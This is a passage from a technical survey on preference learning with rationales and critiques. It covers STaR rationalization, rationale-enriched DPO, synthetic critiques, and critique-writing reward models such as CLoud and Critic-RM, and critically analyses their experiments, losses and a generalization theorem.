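Some constructed labels are probably wrong, since an altered instruction may barely differ from the original, or the first answer may be poor. In those cases the filter discards the correct judgments. Wang and colleagues at Meta reported only the accuracy of verdicts, so we don't know how many of the judgments they trained on had bad reasons. They used only 70-billion-parameter judges, and note that the method needs a starting model that already judges reasonably well.

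### Giving the answer as a hint

Keeping only explanations that reach the correct answer provides no training data for questions the model always gets wrong. For these questions, Zelikman and colleagues marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for a new explanation, a step they call rationalization. If the explanation ended in the correct answer, they added it to the training data with the hint removed from the prompt, so the model learned to write explanations as if it had worked out the answer alone.

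"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on rationales the model wrote itself, starting from ten example rationales for commonsense questions. The training data included only rationales that led to the correct answer. When the model answered a question wrongly, it was given the correct answer as a hint and wrote a new rationale. Accuracy on the commonsense questions was 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with the filtered rationales, and 72.5% when hints were also used. Hints supplied rationales for 8.5% of the training questions. In school mathematics they supplied only 0.5%, and using them barely changed accuracy, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

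Some explanations made little sense even though the answer was correct. One question was where Billy might have been if he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", which was the correct option. Its training had included hints, and it had apparently learned that the hinted answer is always right. Another question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded "tree".

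Using the hint on preference pairs amounts to label-conditioned generation for the pairs where the judge disagreed with the label. These will include difficult pairs, where a good explanation would be especially valuable, but also a disproportionate share of the mislabelled ones. On a mislabelled pair, the judge may have been right the first time, and the hint then makes it write a rationale for the wrong response.

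Zelikman and colleagues also tried drawing more varied samples instead of giving hints, which consistently produced worse models. More answers were right despite incorrect reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became meaningless. The Meta team sampled with similar variety and still improved its judge's verdicts. This may be partly because its model was more than ten times larger, but a judge's verdicts can also improve while its reasons get worse.

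### Merging several annotators' reasons

A model can combine several people's explanations of the same choice. For HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro act as a reviewer and merge the annotators' separate judgments into one reference rationale. For datasets with only labels, they gave the same model the label and had it write a rationale.

Merging starts from reasons people gave, so it is the best grounded of these methods, but also the most expensive. It can still introduce errors. If one annotator prefers a response for its accuracy and another for its layout, the merged text may present both as shared reasons, drop one, or add a connection that neither person made. A judge could then lose reward for giving a good reason that is missing from the reference. Lai and colleagues accept that a choice can have several valid explanations, but think this matters little in practice because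 strong models' reasons usually match the references.

### Human and synthetic reasons compared

In an early comparison, Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of correct answers to commonsense questions. The crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's explanations to human ones. But the human explanations came from a carelessly written dataset, in which one sentence about rivers and valleys appeared more than 400 times. Zelikman and colleagues took the result as a sign that good rationales are hard to get from people, and did not claim that their model matched human level. The crowdworkers were also ranking how well each explanation justified a given answer, and a rationale written to support a given label can do that well even when the label is wrong.

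Cui and colleagues trained a model to write critiques, using examples from GPT-4, and compared it with a version of Shepherd, a model trained on human critiques. On a scale from 1 to 7, their model's critiques averaged 5.92 and Shepherd's averaged 3.23. This is weak evidence that synthetic critiques are better training data than human ones, because Shepherd's dataset had 1,317 critiques and theirs had 255,864. GPT-4 also did the scoring, and may have favoured a model that had learned to write like it.

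Lai and colleagues (2026) write that reference rationales should ideally come from detailed human annotation, but that they used synthetic ones for most of their data because human ones are scarce. When Gemini 3 Pro judged pairs and reached the right verdict, its reasons failed to match the reference in 5.6% of cases on HelpSteer3, where the references came from human reasons, and in below 2% on the two datasets where Gemini had written the references from labels alone. The datasets differ in other ways, and Gemini also decided what counted as a match. But a model tends to agree with references it wrote itself, so a low failure rate against synthetic references may partly measure similarity to the model that wrote them.

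## Adding reasons to the preference optimization loss

When NVIDIA trained a judge on full justifications, the label took up only one or two of the roughly 100 tokens in each training text. Rationale-enriched DPO (RDPO), which Just and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the label and the rationale separate terms in the loss, with a weight to balance them. RDPO trains a policy that answers prompts without writing a rationale.

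### Deriving the loss

Just and colleagues start from the probability that a label and a rationale occur together, which the chain rule of probability splits in two:

P(w ≻ ℓ, r | x) = P(w ≻ ℓ | x) · P(r | x, w ≻ ℓ).

Here x is the prompt, r is the rationale, and w ≻ ℓ means that response w won against response ℓ. For the probability of the label, they use DPO's expression. For the probability of the rationale, they show the policy the prompt and both responses, ask it why w is better, and take the probability it assigns to the rationale in the dataset. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a weight γ on the rationale gives the RDPO loss:

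−ln σ( β ln(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − β ln(π(ℓ|x) / π₀(ℓ|x)) ) − γ ln π(r | x, w ≻ ℓ).

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary DPO, and setting γ = 1 gives the likelihood that the chain rule implies. Any other value is chosen for practical reasons.

The rationale term is the ordinary supervised loss for training a model to reproduce text. The chain rule holds for any two events, so the derivation doesn't show that learning to explain a label improves the policy's answers. The two terms affect each other only through the parameters they share. Training may teach the policy to write "the first response is more direct" when asked for an explanation, and the hope is that the same parameter changes also make its own answers more direct.

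The chain rule also allows the reason to come first, with the label conditioned on it, as in a judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict. Just and colleagues put the label first, which suits rationales generated with the label already known.

### How much weight the rationale gets

Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy has raised the winner's log-probability by 2 and lowered the loser's by 1.1. The implied gap is 0.31 and the preference term is about 0.55. If the rationale has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5 each, it adds 60 to the loss before weighting. The main experiments use γ = 2, which raises the rationale's contribution to 120, more than 200 times the preference term.

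How quickly a loss changes matters more than its size. In this example, raising the rationale's log-probability by 1 lowers the loss by 2, while raising the winner's by 1 lowers it by only 0.04. If the program averages over the rationale's tokens instead of summing, the 2 becomes 0.05, which is close to the winner's 0.04. The paper's formula uses the sum, and Just and colleagues don't mention dividing by length. With a sum, an 80-token rationale also counts about twice as much as a 40-token one, even if it is no more informative.

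They tried six values of γ from 1 to 10 on three models. The table shows the range of win rates against a DPO model on Orca, one of their two datasets, with the general and detailed rationales described earlier.

| Model | General rationales | Detailed rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60–63% | 60–66% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 55–62% | 56–60% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 55–58% | 48–51% |

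A tenfold change in γ made little difference and produced no consistent trend. The method may be robust to γ. But if the program sums over tokens, the rationale term already dominates the loss at γ = 1, and making it larger would change little because many optimisers rescale their updates.

Testing weights well below 1 would help to tell these apart. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test of five weights for a related loss, DPO plus a supervised term on the winning response. The best weight was 0.03. A weight of 0.5 made the supervised term about as large as the preference term at the start of training, so at 0.03 it would be only about 6% as large. A rationale is a different kind of text from a winning response, so its best weight could be quite different, but it may still lie outside the tested range of 1 to 10.

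### What the experiments found

In the 2024 version of their paper, Just and colleagues mostly trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open 7-billion-parameter model that also wrote the rationales. They took 12,000 training pairs and 512 test examples from each of two datasets: Intel's Orca DPO Pairs and a version of UltraFeedback with two responses per prompt. They first fine-tuned the model for one pass on the winning responses, and used the result as both a baseline and the reference model. Then they trained it for one more pass with either DPO or RDPO. GPT-4o judged the resulting responses three times with the order shuffled, and they estimated the error on each win rate at less than 3 percentage points.

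On Orca, DPO reached a win rate of about 60% against the fine-tuned baseline with 9,000 pairs and then levelled off. RDPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. The claim that rationales reduce the data needed by up to a factor of three comes from this comparison. The factor is imprecise because DPO's win rate was barely rising near 9,000 pairs, so an error of 2 percentage points in either curve could change the number of pairs DPO needs to match RDPO by thousands.

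On UltraFeedback, RDPO had a similar advantage, but DPO got worse as the training set grew. Just and colleagues think DPO was overfitting and exploiting length, since the winning responses are longer on average than the losing ones (1,305 characters against 1,124). GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback scores, so the result doesn't directly show that rationales would reduce the need for human labels.

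In direct comparisons, RDPO models trained on as few as 1,000 pairs beat DPO models trained on 11,000 Orca pairs or 12,000 UltraFeedback pairs. With more data, RDPO's win rate rose above 60% on both datasets, but the exact rate is unclear. For the same model on Orca, the test of different γ values gives 57% at γ = 2, while a table on longer training gives 74% to 76% after one pass. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Second and third passes over the data did not help.

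The rationale term also works with other losses. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) needs no reference model and combines fine-tuning on the preferred responses with preference learning in a single stage. A model trained using ORPO with rationales at γ = 10 won 55% of comparisons against the ordinary ORPO model and lost 43%.

Just and colleagues also tested the models on two outside benchmarks. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions scored by exact match, RDPO models answered 35.7% correctly after training on Orca and 33.1% after training on UltraFeedback, compared with 34.9% and 31.5% for DPO models. These gains are small, but they don't depend on a judge's ratings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark judged by GPT-4-turbo, RDPO improved on DPO for both Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ORPO training made the Mistral model worse than it had been before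 training, but improved it when rationales were added.

### Changing the rationales

If reasons help because they identify what made the preferred response better, accurate reasons should help more than inaccurate ones. Just and colleagues tested this by shuffling the detailed rationales among the pairs, so that each was attached to two responses it did not describe. The model trained on shuffled rationales won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the originals. The researchers also negated the general rationales, for example by changing praise for a response's directness into the opposite. The model trained on negated rationales won 10% of comparisons and lost 87%.

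The shuffled result rules out the idea that any extra text would help. But the model trained on shuffled rationales wins less than 1% of comparisons with the original RDPO model, which is suspiciously low. If the original beats DPO only about 60% of the time, DPO should win roughly 40% of comparisons with it, so the shuffled model is probably far worse than one trained with no rationales at all. Heavy training on text unrelated to the prompt may have taught it to ignore prompts. If so, the test shows that irrelevant text does harm, but not how much the correct reasons help.

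The reversed rationales are better evidence that content matters, because they still described qualities of the responses. A model that learns to praise rambling answers may start to write them. But the reversed text also contradicts the preference term, so some of the damage could come from training the model towards two incompatible goals.

A more informative control would be relevant text that gives no reason for the preference, such as a neutral summary of both responses. If summaries helped as much as rationales, the benefit would not come from explaining why one response won.

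The comparison of general and detailed rationales also casts doubt on the role of accurate reasons. Models trained on general rationales improved sooner, which Just and colleagues attribute to qualities such as clarity and conciseness recurring across many pairs. Both kinds eventually did about equally well with the main Mistral model. Yet in one published example, on hormones that the kidneys secrete, the two rationales contradict each other. According to the general one, the winner is better because it simply names the kidneys, while the other response gives too much detail. According to the detailed one, the winner is better because it explains the hormones erythropoietin and renin, while the other response doesn't name the hormones.

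At least one of these accounts must be wrong about the responses. Mistral was told which response had won and wrote a plausible argument for it both times. A single example can't show how common such errors are, but RDPO evidently worked even with some of them in its training data. Zephyr was more sensitive to the type of rationale. It matched DPO when trained on detailed rationales and beat it when trained on general ones.

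It made little difference which model wrote the rationales. Just and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-Mini, which has about 3 billion parameters, write rationales for Orca, and trained the first two models on each set. All the combinations beat DPO, and models did slightly better when they learned from their own rationales.

It is odd that a model can learn from text it wrote itself. If it samples a rationale r from its own distribution π and then trains on r under the same prompt, the average gradient at the start is

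E[∇ ln π(r)] = Σ π(r) · ∇π(r) / π(r) = ∇ Σ π(r) = ∇1 = 0.

On average, then, the rationale term would initially have no effect. In practice, the model had been fine-tuned since writing the rationales, and its sampling may have favoured its most likely phrases. Training on its old text would pull it back towards how it wrote before fine-tuning. That could preserve abilities that fine-tuning or DPO would otherwise erode, which would fit both the TriviaQA results and the small advantage of a model's own rationales. If so, part of the benefit has nothing to do with explaining preferences.

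### The generalization theorem

Just and colleagues argue theoretically that rationales should reduce the data needed for training. Let S be a prompt with its two responses, Z the label, R the rationale and n the number of pairs. They compare a model θ trained to predict Z from S and R with a model θ′ trained to predict Z from S alone. A model's generalization error is the gap between its loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data.

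The theorem uses entropy, H, which measures how uncertain a quantity is, and mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. H(R|Z) is the uncertainty left in the rationale once the label is known. The argument has two conditions:

- H(R|Z) ≤ η₁ and H(Z|R) ≤ η₂, so the rationale and the label largely determine each other.
- I(θ; S | Z, R) ≤ δ, so the trained model stores little about the prompts and responses beyond what the labels and rationales already contain.

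If s measures how widely the loss varies, the theorem bounds the two errors by

with rationales: √( (2s²/n) · (I(θ; Z) + δ + η₁) )

without rationales: √( (2s²/n) · (I(θ′; Z) + I(θ′; S | Z)) ).

Intuitively, a model trained without rationales has to store many details of the responses, because the labels alone don't show which ones matter. Suppose each model stores 100 units of information about the labels, θ′ (the model without rationales) stores another 800 about the responses, and δ + η₁ is 200. The total is then 300 with rationales and 900 without, so the model with rationales reaches the same bound with a third of the data.

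However, the theorem is about predicting preference labels with the rationale as input, while the RDPO policy in the experiments answers prompts without a rationale. If a rationale identifies the better response, a model given that rationale can predict the label without using the responses, but this won't help it write a good answer.

The condition on η₁ is also very restrictive. A label is a choice between two options, so if H(R|Z) is close to zero, there are effectively only two rationales in the whole dataset, such as "Response 1 is better" and "Response 2 is better". These restate the label. Real rationales vary widely from prompt to prompt. If the model that assigned the 40-token rationale a loss of 60 is well calibrated, and that rationale is typical, H(R|Z) is at least 60.

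The bound also seems to be missing a factor of n. The proof limits what the model stores about the rationales, given the labels, to the entropy of those rationales. But the model learns from n rationales, whose total entropy is n times that of one if the pairs are independent. Replacing η₁ with nη₁ leaves a bound of at least √(2s²η₁), or about 11s when η₁ = 60, however large the dataset is. η₁ could instead refer to the whole dataset, but then thousands of rationales together would need to contain almost no information beyond their labels.

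Just and colleagues take the failure of shuffled rationales as support for the theorem, describing these rationales as having a large η₁. But shuffling can hardly change η₁, because it keeps the same collection of texts and loses at most what each rationale revealed about its label. The label has an entropy of at most ln 2, so H(R|Z) can rise by no more than 0.69. Shuffling destroys the connection between the rationale and the responses, which η₁ doesn't measure.

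The paper's other analysis rates a rationale by how reliably it supports the labelled winner. This has a related problem, because the training data already contains the label. Neither analysis measures whether a rationale identifies the feature that mattered, as the reason about respiration did in the oxygen example. Rationales may well save data, but the evidence for this comes from the experiments.

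### Other explanations of the gain

RDPO adds a supervised loss to DPO, and such a loss can help even without rationales. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reasoning preference optimisation, which adds a supervised term on the winning response because DPO alone teaches a model to tell good responses from bad ones but not to generate them. In video generation, *Reg-DPO* (2025) reports that a supervised term stopped performance from declining during DPO training. A supervised term might also have reduced the decline that Just and colleagues saw with DPO on UltraFeedback.

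The models were fine-tuned on the winning responses before DPO, and standard ORPO includes a supervised loss on those responses. The ORPO result therefore suggests that rationales add something beyond a basic supervised loss. The experiments don't include DPO with a supervised term on the winning responses during preference training, which would be a fairer baseline for RDPO.

Some rationales also repeat the winning answer. In one example, the prompt is about how much someone pays a group of actors per episode, and the detailed rationale restates the winner's three figures: $60,000 for the minor characters, $225,000 for the major ones and $285,000 in total. Training on this rationale exposes the policy to the correct answer a second time. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the winning responses plays a dominant role in DPO, so extra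 exposure to those responses could matter more than an explanation of why they won.

The additional text also takes computing time. To learn a rationale, the policy has to process the prompt and both responses again, which roughly doubles the work per pair if the rationale is short. On that estimate, training on 3,000 pairs with rationales takes as much computing as training on 6,000 without. DPO needed 9,000 pairs, so rationales reduce the number of pairs by a factor of three but the computing by a factor of only about 1.5, not counting the computing needed to generate the rationales. If people have to label each pair, the reduction in data may matter more than the reduction in computing.

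The judging criteria probably account for some of the gain too. GPT-4o, the judge, was asked which response was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", so a policy that learned only to be brief would do well. Mistral's rationales often cite conciseness as a strength, and RDPO models write much shorter responses than DPO models.

AlpacaEval gives some evidence that brevity doesn't fully explain RDPO's better results. Its raw win rate tends to favour long answers, yet RDPO models scored higher than the original models while writing shorter ones. They also had higher length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for length. These results and the TriviaQA scores make it likely that RDPO improved more than style, at least for these models. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reasons.

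### Putting the reasons before the response

Some related methods compare texts that contain reasoning, instead of giving the rationale its own loss. PORT puts reasoning traces inside the two responses. *ExPO* (2025) uses either an expert's reasoning or the model's own explanation as the winning response in DPO. Expert reasoning typically has a much lower log-probability than the losing response, which the model wrote itself. With DPO, the model can therefore learn to favour the expert's text without becoming much more likely to write it. Generating new explanations as the model improves worked better. The slight advantage of a model's own rationales in RDPO is consistent with this, although ExPO's explanations show how to solve a problem rather than compare two answers.

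In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) place a rationale before each response but exclude its tokens from the loss. They train models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to represent the preferences of people in five countries. For each pair, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct receives the person's demographic details and the label, then writes rationales based on five kinds of psychological and cultural theory, such as theories of personality traits and moral values. DPO then compares the two responses, each with its rationale as context. After training, the model writes its own rationale before choosing a response.

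Dey and colleagues left the rationales out of the loss because several explanations may be equally plausible for one choice, and a model trained to reproduce one of them could overfit to an arbitrary explanation. The contradictory kidney rationales show that this concern is reasonable. RDPO does the opposite, adding a loss that applies only to the rationale.

The table gives their overall scores, which measure how closely each model's answers match those of real people on personality, culture, values and morality. The maximum is 1.

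| Training | USA | India | Brazil | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.655 | 0.620 | 0.558 | 0.580 | 0.563 |
| With DPO | 0.683 | 0.653 | 0.588 | 0.613 | 0.590 |
| With DPO and generic rationales | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.600 | 0.632 | 0.610 |
| With DPO and theory-based rationales | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.618 | 0.647 | 0.703 |

Generic rationales raised the score in every country, by about 0.02 on average. The 95% confidence intervals overlap or touch in each case, so the consistency across countries is stronger evidence than any single difference. Theory-based rationales added another 0.04 on average, mostly in India and Italy. The model can't have made these gains by imitating the rationales, because the loss excludes them. A judge's bias toward short answers is also an unlikely cause, because only the culture part of the score uses GPT-4o. The other three parts compare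 the model's answers with survey data.

The theory-based models also scored higher than Skywork-Reward-V2 on PersonalizedRewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the response a particular user would prefer (66.89% compared with 64.40%). Skywork-Reward-V2 is a scalar model that was not designed for particular populations, so this comparison is less demanding than it looks.

The rationales reveal the labels during training, because each one explains why its response won or lost. The model could lower its DPO loss by using those cues instead of learning what people value. When it later writes its own rationale, it has no label to rely on, so the higher scores suggest that it learned more than the cues. But Dey and colleagues did not test an ordinary DPO model that also reasons before answering, so some of the improvement may come from writing a rationale at the time of use rather than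 from training on rationales.

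## Scoring a response after writing a critique of it

A reward model can also use written reasoning at inference time, by reading or writing a critique of a response before scoring it. It still outputs one number, so developers can train it with the Bradley-Terry loss and use it like any other scalar reward model.

In the oxygen example, an ordinary scalar model has to recognize, in a single pass over the response, that respiration consumes oxygen. If the response is followed by a critique that includes this fact, the model only has to learn to lower the score when a critique reports a false claim.

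### Critiques from a separate model

The simplest method uses a separate language model to write the critiques. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) prompted a critic model for a short critique of each response, appended it to the response, and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text. They gave the critic one response at a time, without the preference label. The reward model doesn't learn to write critiques, so the same critic has to write one for every response the reward model later scores.

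The experiments used 5,000 human-labelled pairs, six critics and three starting models. The baseline was trained on the same pairs for the same number of steps, but without critiques. Training and testing with critiques took more compute than the baseline, because critiques lengthen every text and the critic also has to run on the test responses. The table gives RewardBench scores, averaged over the four categories, for three of the six critics.

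| Starting model | No critiques | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Command R+ | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 49.7 | 47.0 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| Command 35B, base | 56.5 | 57.3 | 61.4 | 68.0 |
| Command R 35B | 69.5 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 70.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped the 35B base model more than the 7B one. They barely helped Command R, which is the 35B base model after further training that included preference data. Critiques from five of the six critics lowered Command R's score by about 4 to 8 points. Even without critiques, Command R scored higher than the 35B base model did with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques.

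Different models can write conflicting critiques of the same response. For a list of uses for a paperclip, Command R+'s critique described the suggestions as creative and practical, while GPT-4 Turbo's described them as lacking in depth and creativity. This may matter little for training, since the same model critiques both responses in a pair, and if it is equally harsh on both, the gap between their scores doesn't change. In an early trial, a small set of human critiques worked slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

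### How many pairs a critique is worth

Ye and colleagues claim that a high-quality critique is worth roughly 40 ordinary preference pairs. The 35B base model scored higher with 5,000 pairs and GPT-4 Turbo's critiques than with 200,000 plain pairs, 40 times as many. By the same method, a pair with Command R+ critiques is worth about 18 plain pairs, and one with critiques from Command R or Llama-2-70B about 12. These ratios are much higher than the factor of three reported for rationale-enriched DPO.

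However, the ratios apply only to a dataset of 5,000 pairs. When Ye and colleagues added Command R+ critiques to larger datasets, the advantage shrank. At 200,000 pairs, the models with and without critiques scored about the same, so a critiqued pair was worth about one plain pair. They did not test GPT-4 Turbo's critiques on the larger datasets, and those might have kept more of their advantage.

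The models trained on 5,000 pairs also performed poorly. On Chat, the easiest category, the 35B base model picked the right response 24.9% of the time without critiques and 38.3% with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, while random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on Chat reached 91% with more data. A ratio measured with so little data is weak evidence of how many labels critiques would save for a developer whose reward model already works.

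GPT-4 Turbo also critiqued every test response, so the comparison is between a 35B model without GPT-4's help and one with it. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) lists a RewardBench score of 86.0 for the same version of GPT-4 prompted as a judge. Much of what the critiques added may therefore be GPT-4's own judgment.

Ye and colleagues argue that critiques do more than transfer a stronger model's knowledge. When Command R+ scored responses directly, it got only 6.7% of Reasoning pairs right, while the 35B base model trained with its critiques got 81.4%. But many of Command R+'s errors were ties, which counted as wrong. This control is weak because Command R+'s accuracy may understate its ability to judge the responses.

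### Training one model to write and score

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, removed the need for a separate critic at the time of use. Their method, called CLoud, has four steps:

1. A stronger teacher model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, writes a critique of each response in the training pairs.
2. The reward model learns to reproduce these critiques.
3. It then writes its own critiques of the same responses, and these replace the teacher's.
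4. The researchers add a scoring layer and train the whole model on the new critiques.

If c_w and c_ℓ are the critiques of the winning and losing responses, the loss in the last step is

−ln σ( r(x, w, c_w) − r(x, ℓ, c_ℓ) ) − λ ( ln p(c_w | x, w) + ln p(c_ℓ | x, ℓ) ).

The first part of the training objective is the Bradley-Terry loss, with scores that now depend on the critiques. The second part, weighted by λ, trains the model to write the critiques. At first this second part has no effect on average, just as training a policy on rationales it has just sampled has none. It mainly keeps the model from losing its ability to write critiques as it learns to score. The best λ was 1.25 for an 8B model and 0.75 for a 70B one.

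The baselines were scalar reward models trained from the same Llama-3 base models and on the same pairs as CLoud, with learning rates tuned separately. The 405B model had supplied both the preference labels and the critiques. CLoud raised the average RewardBench score by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 at 70B. It used more compute than the baselines, and the critiques gave it more information from the 405B model than the labels alone.

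The 8B CLoud model beat the ordinary 70B model on Chat and Safety. If a response has 400 tokens and its critique has 300, the 8B model processes 700 tokens and the 70B model 400, so the smaller model does about a fifth of the arithmetic. Writing a critique one token at a time is slow, but in these two categories it improved accuracy with less arithmetic than using a larger model.

The benefit was smaller when Ankner and colleagues used the reward models to choose among responses. In best-of-16 selection, a policy writes 16 responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, CLoud's choices raised the win rate by 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B. The 405B teacher also judged this test, which may have favoured a reward model that had learned from the teacher's critiques.

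A correct score doesn't guarantee a sound critique. One test question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, and the answer is −2. The 8B CLoud model scored the correct solution at 0.0027 and a wrong solution, whose answer was −1, at −0.0149. The model ranked them correctly, but its critique of the wrong solution states that −1 is the only valid answer. The model criticised both solutions mainly for explaining too little. The scoring layer can also use the response itself, so the model may have recognised the better solution without relying on its critiques.

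### Why the model trains on its own critiques

Suppose the response alone indicates the right winner 73% of the time, the teacher's critiques 90% of the time, and the model's own critiques 65% of the time. A model trained to score with the teacher's critiques will learn to follow the critique whenever it conflicts with the response. In use, the model has its own critiques instead of the teacher's, so it will be right 65% of the time. If it had trained on its own critiques, it would have learned to rely on them less and been right 73% of the time.

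Ankner and colleagues tested this by skipping the third step, so that the model learned to score from the teacher's critiques. RewardBench scores fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B. Subtracting these losses from CLoud's gains puts the 8B model about one point below an ordinary reward model and the 70B model almost three points above. In best-of-16 selection, both sizes did worse than the ordinary models. The 8B model may have lost more on RewardBench because its critiques differ more from the 405B teacher's.

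The mismatch is probably worse when the teacher is given the scores in advance. *MuseCritic* (2026) applies the CLoud method to songs, using critiques that Gemini-3-Pro wrote after being given each song's scores. A model trained to score from those critiques could learn to recover the score from hints in the text. MuseCritic instead trains its scoring layers on critiques that the model itself wrote from the song and a rubric.

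*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which covers responses about images and video, trained the scoring layer on reference critiques instead of the model's own. More than 50 annotators ranked responses and explained their rankings. GPT-4o then expanded the explanations, because training on the short originals brought no significant improvement. The aim was to avoid noise from the model's own critiques early in training, which CLoud reduces by teaching the model to write critiques before it learns to score. The 7B reward model outperformed several models of around 72B parameters, so training on reference critiques can work well, but this doesn't show that it works better than training on critiques the model writes itself.

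Regenerating critiques may not remove the mismatch completely. CLoud learns to reproduce a teacher's critiques and then writes its own for the same responses, so these may be better than the critiques it would write for unfamiliar responses. Developers could avoid this by training the critic on one part of the data and having it write critiques for the rest.

### Doing without a stronger teacher

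A developer of one of the strongest models may have no better model to write critiques. Critic-RM, which Yu and colleagues developed at Meta, takes its critiques from the model it will train as the reward model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. Critic-RM keeps a pair only if the preferred response has the higher average score. The model then either summarises its critiques of each response or ranks them and keeps the best two.

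Critic-RM also shifts its emphasis from writing critiques to scoring responses during training. The loss is λ times the critique loss plus (1 − λ) times the Bradley-Terry loss. In the first of two passes through the data, λ is 1, so the model only learns to write critiques. In the second, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because critique writing benefits from longer training, while reward models tend to overfit after more than one pass. Keeping λ constant or training on scores first gave worse results.

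They also rebuilt the earlier methods with the same preference pairs and starting model, so this is the best-controlled comparison of the group. The last column gives scores averaged over 32 critiques per response.

| Method | RewardBench, one critique | With 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scalar model | 86.4 | – |
| Critiques as input (Ye and colleagues) | 87.3 | – |
| CLoud | 87.6 | 88.5 |
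| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 90.5 | 91.0 |

CLoud beat an ordinary reward model by only 1.2 points in Yu and colleagues' experiment, compared with 5.84 in the original 70B experiment. The two experiments used different training data, and Ankner and colleagues started with a base model, while Yu and colleagues started with one already trained to follow instructions. Together with the Command R result, this suggests that critiques add less when the starting model already judges well, whatever its size.

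Critic-RM kept a lead of three to four points, but with ranked critiques, about 60% of the total gain came from the Safety category, where the score rose from 83.8 to 94.1. Yu and colleagues used a different critique prompt for each type of task, in both training and testing. For safety, they included the instruction that the better response should neither answer harmful requests nor refuse harmless ones, which is close to what RewardBench's Safety category tests. An ordinary reward model has to learn this rule from the labels, so part of the gain may come from the instructions.

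Critic-RM's results on other data suggest that the prompt isn't the whole explanation. On CrossEval, which covers skills such as coding and tool use, the ordinary reward model averaged 70.1, CLoud 72.0, and Critic-RM 73.0 or 74.7, depending on the version. The original Llama model, prompted as a judge with no further training, scored 71.8. Ordinary reward training apparently made the model slightly worse at judging unfamiliar tasks, and training with critiques avoided this.

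Critic-RM's critiques were also better at identifying incorrect answers. In a test by Yu and colleagues, the critiques' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 88, compared with 81 for the original Llama's and 82 for CLoud's.

Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM needs only 10% of the labelled data to surpass the ordinary reward model. The original Llama already scored 84.0 on RewardBench as a judge, only 2.4 points below the ordinary reward model trained on all the data. Critic-RM can draw on that ability from the start, so the saving might be much smaller for a model that judges poorly. Critic-RM's critiques were still useful with the full dataset, unlike those in the Command R+ experiment.

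### Averaging over several critiques

A model that samples its critiques can score the same response several times. With N critiques, the final score is the average

(1/N) Σ r(x, y, cᵢ).

Averaging scores over several critiques reduces only the errors that differ from one critique to the next. If these errors make up 10% of the variance in the score's error, averaging over 16 critiques reduces the total variance by about 9%.

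Averaging a response's scores over several critiques has produced only small gains. Ankner and colleagues found that averaging over up to 16 critiques helped only in RewardBench's Reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. Within that category, the 8B model improved consistently only on solutions of one or two sentences, and its accuracy on longer ones fell after eight critiques. Averaging didn't help in best-of-16 selection, where 16 critiques per response add up to 256 per prompt. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the CLoud model using critiques from DeepSeek-V2.5, and it also barely improved with eight critiques.

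With 32 critiques, Yu and colleagues found slightly larger gains of 0.5 to 0.9 points, mostly in Reasoning and Safety. They sampled at a temperature of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for Ankner and colleagues, so their critiques probably varied more.

### A number instead of a written score

A model that can write a critique could also write its score as text, without a scoring layer. *Think, then Score* (2026), which describes a video reward model, argues against this because the usual training loss treats scores as unrelated categories. If the correct score is 5 and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, whether the remaining probability is on 4 or on 1. Reinforcement learning has a related problem because it makes a wrong score less likely without indicating whether the right one is higher or lower.

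The Bradley-Terry loss always pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, which is a good reason to keep a scoring layer when training on preference pairs. This reason is weaker for a judge that reads both responses and names the winner, because with only two possible verdicts, lowering the probability of the wrong one raises the probability of the right one.

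## Open evaluator models that write feedback before a verdict

In 2023, many researchers used GPT-4 to score other models' answers. This was expensive, and OpenAI could change the model at any time. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) put the cost of grading four models in four sizes on 1,000 prompts at over $2,000. Several groups therefore trained smaller open models to imitate GPT-4's judgments. These evaluators write feedback before giving a score or a choice.

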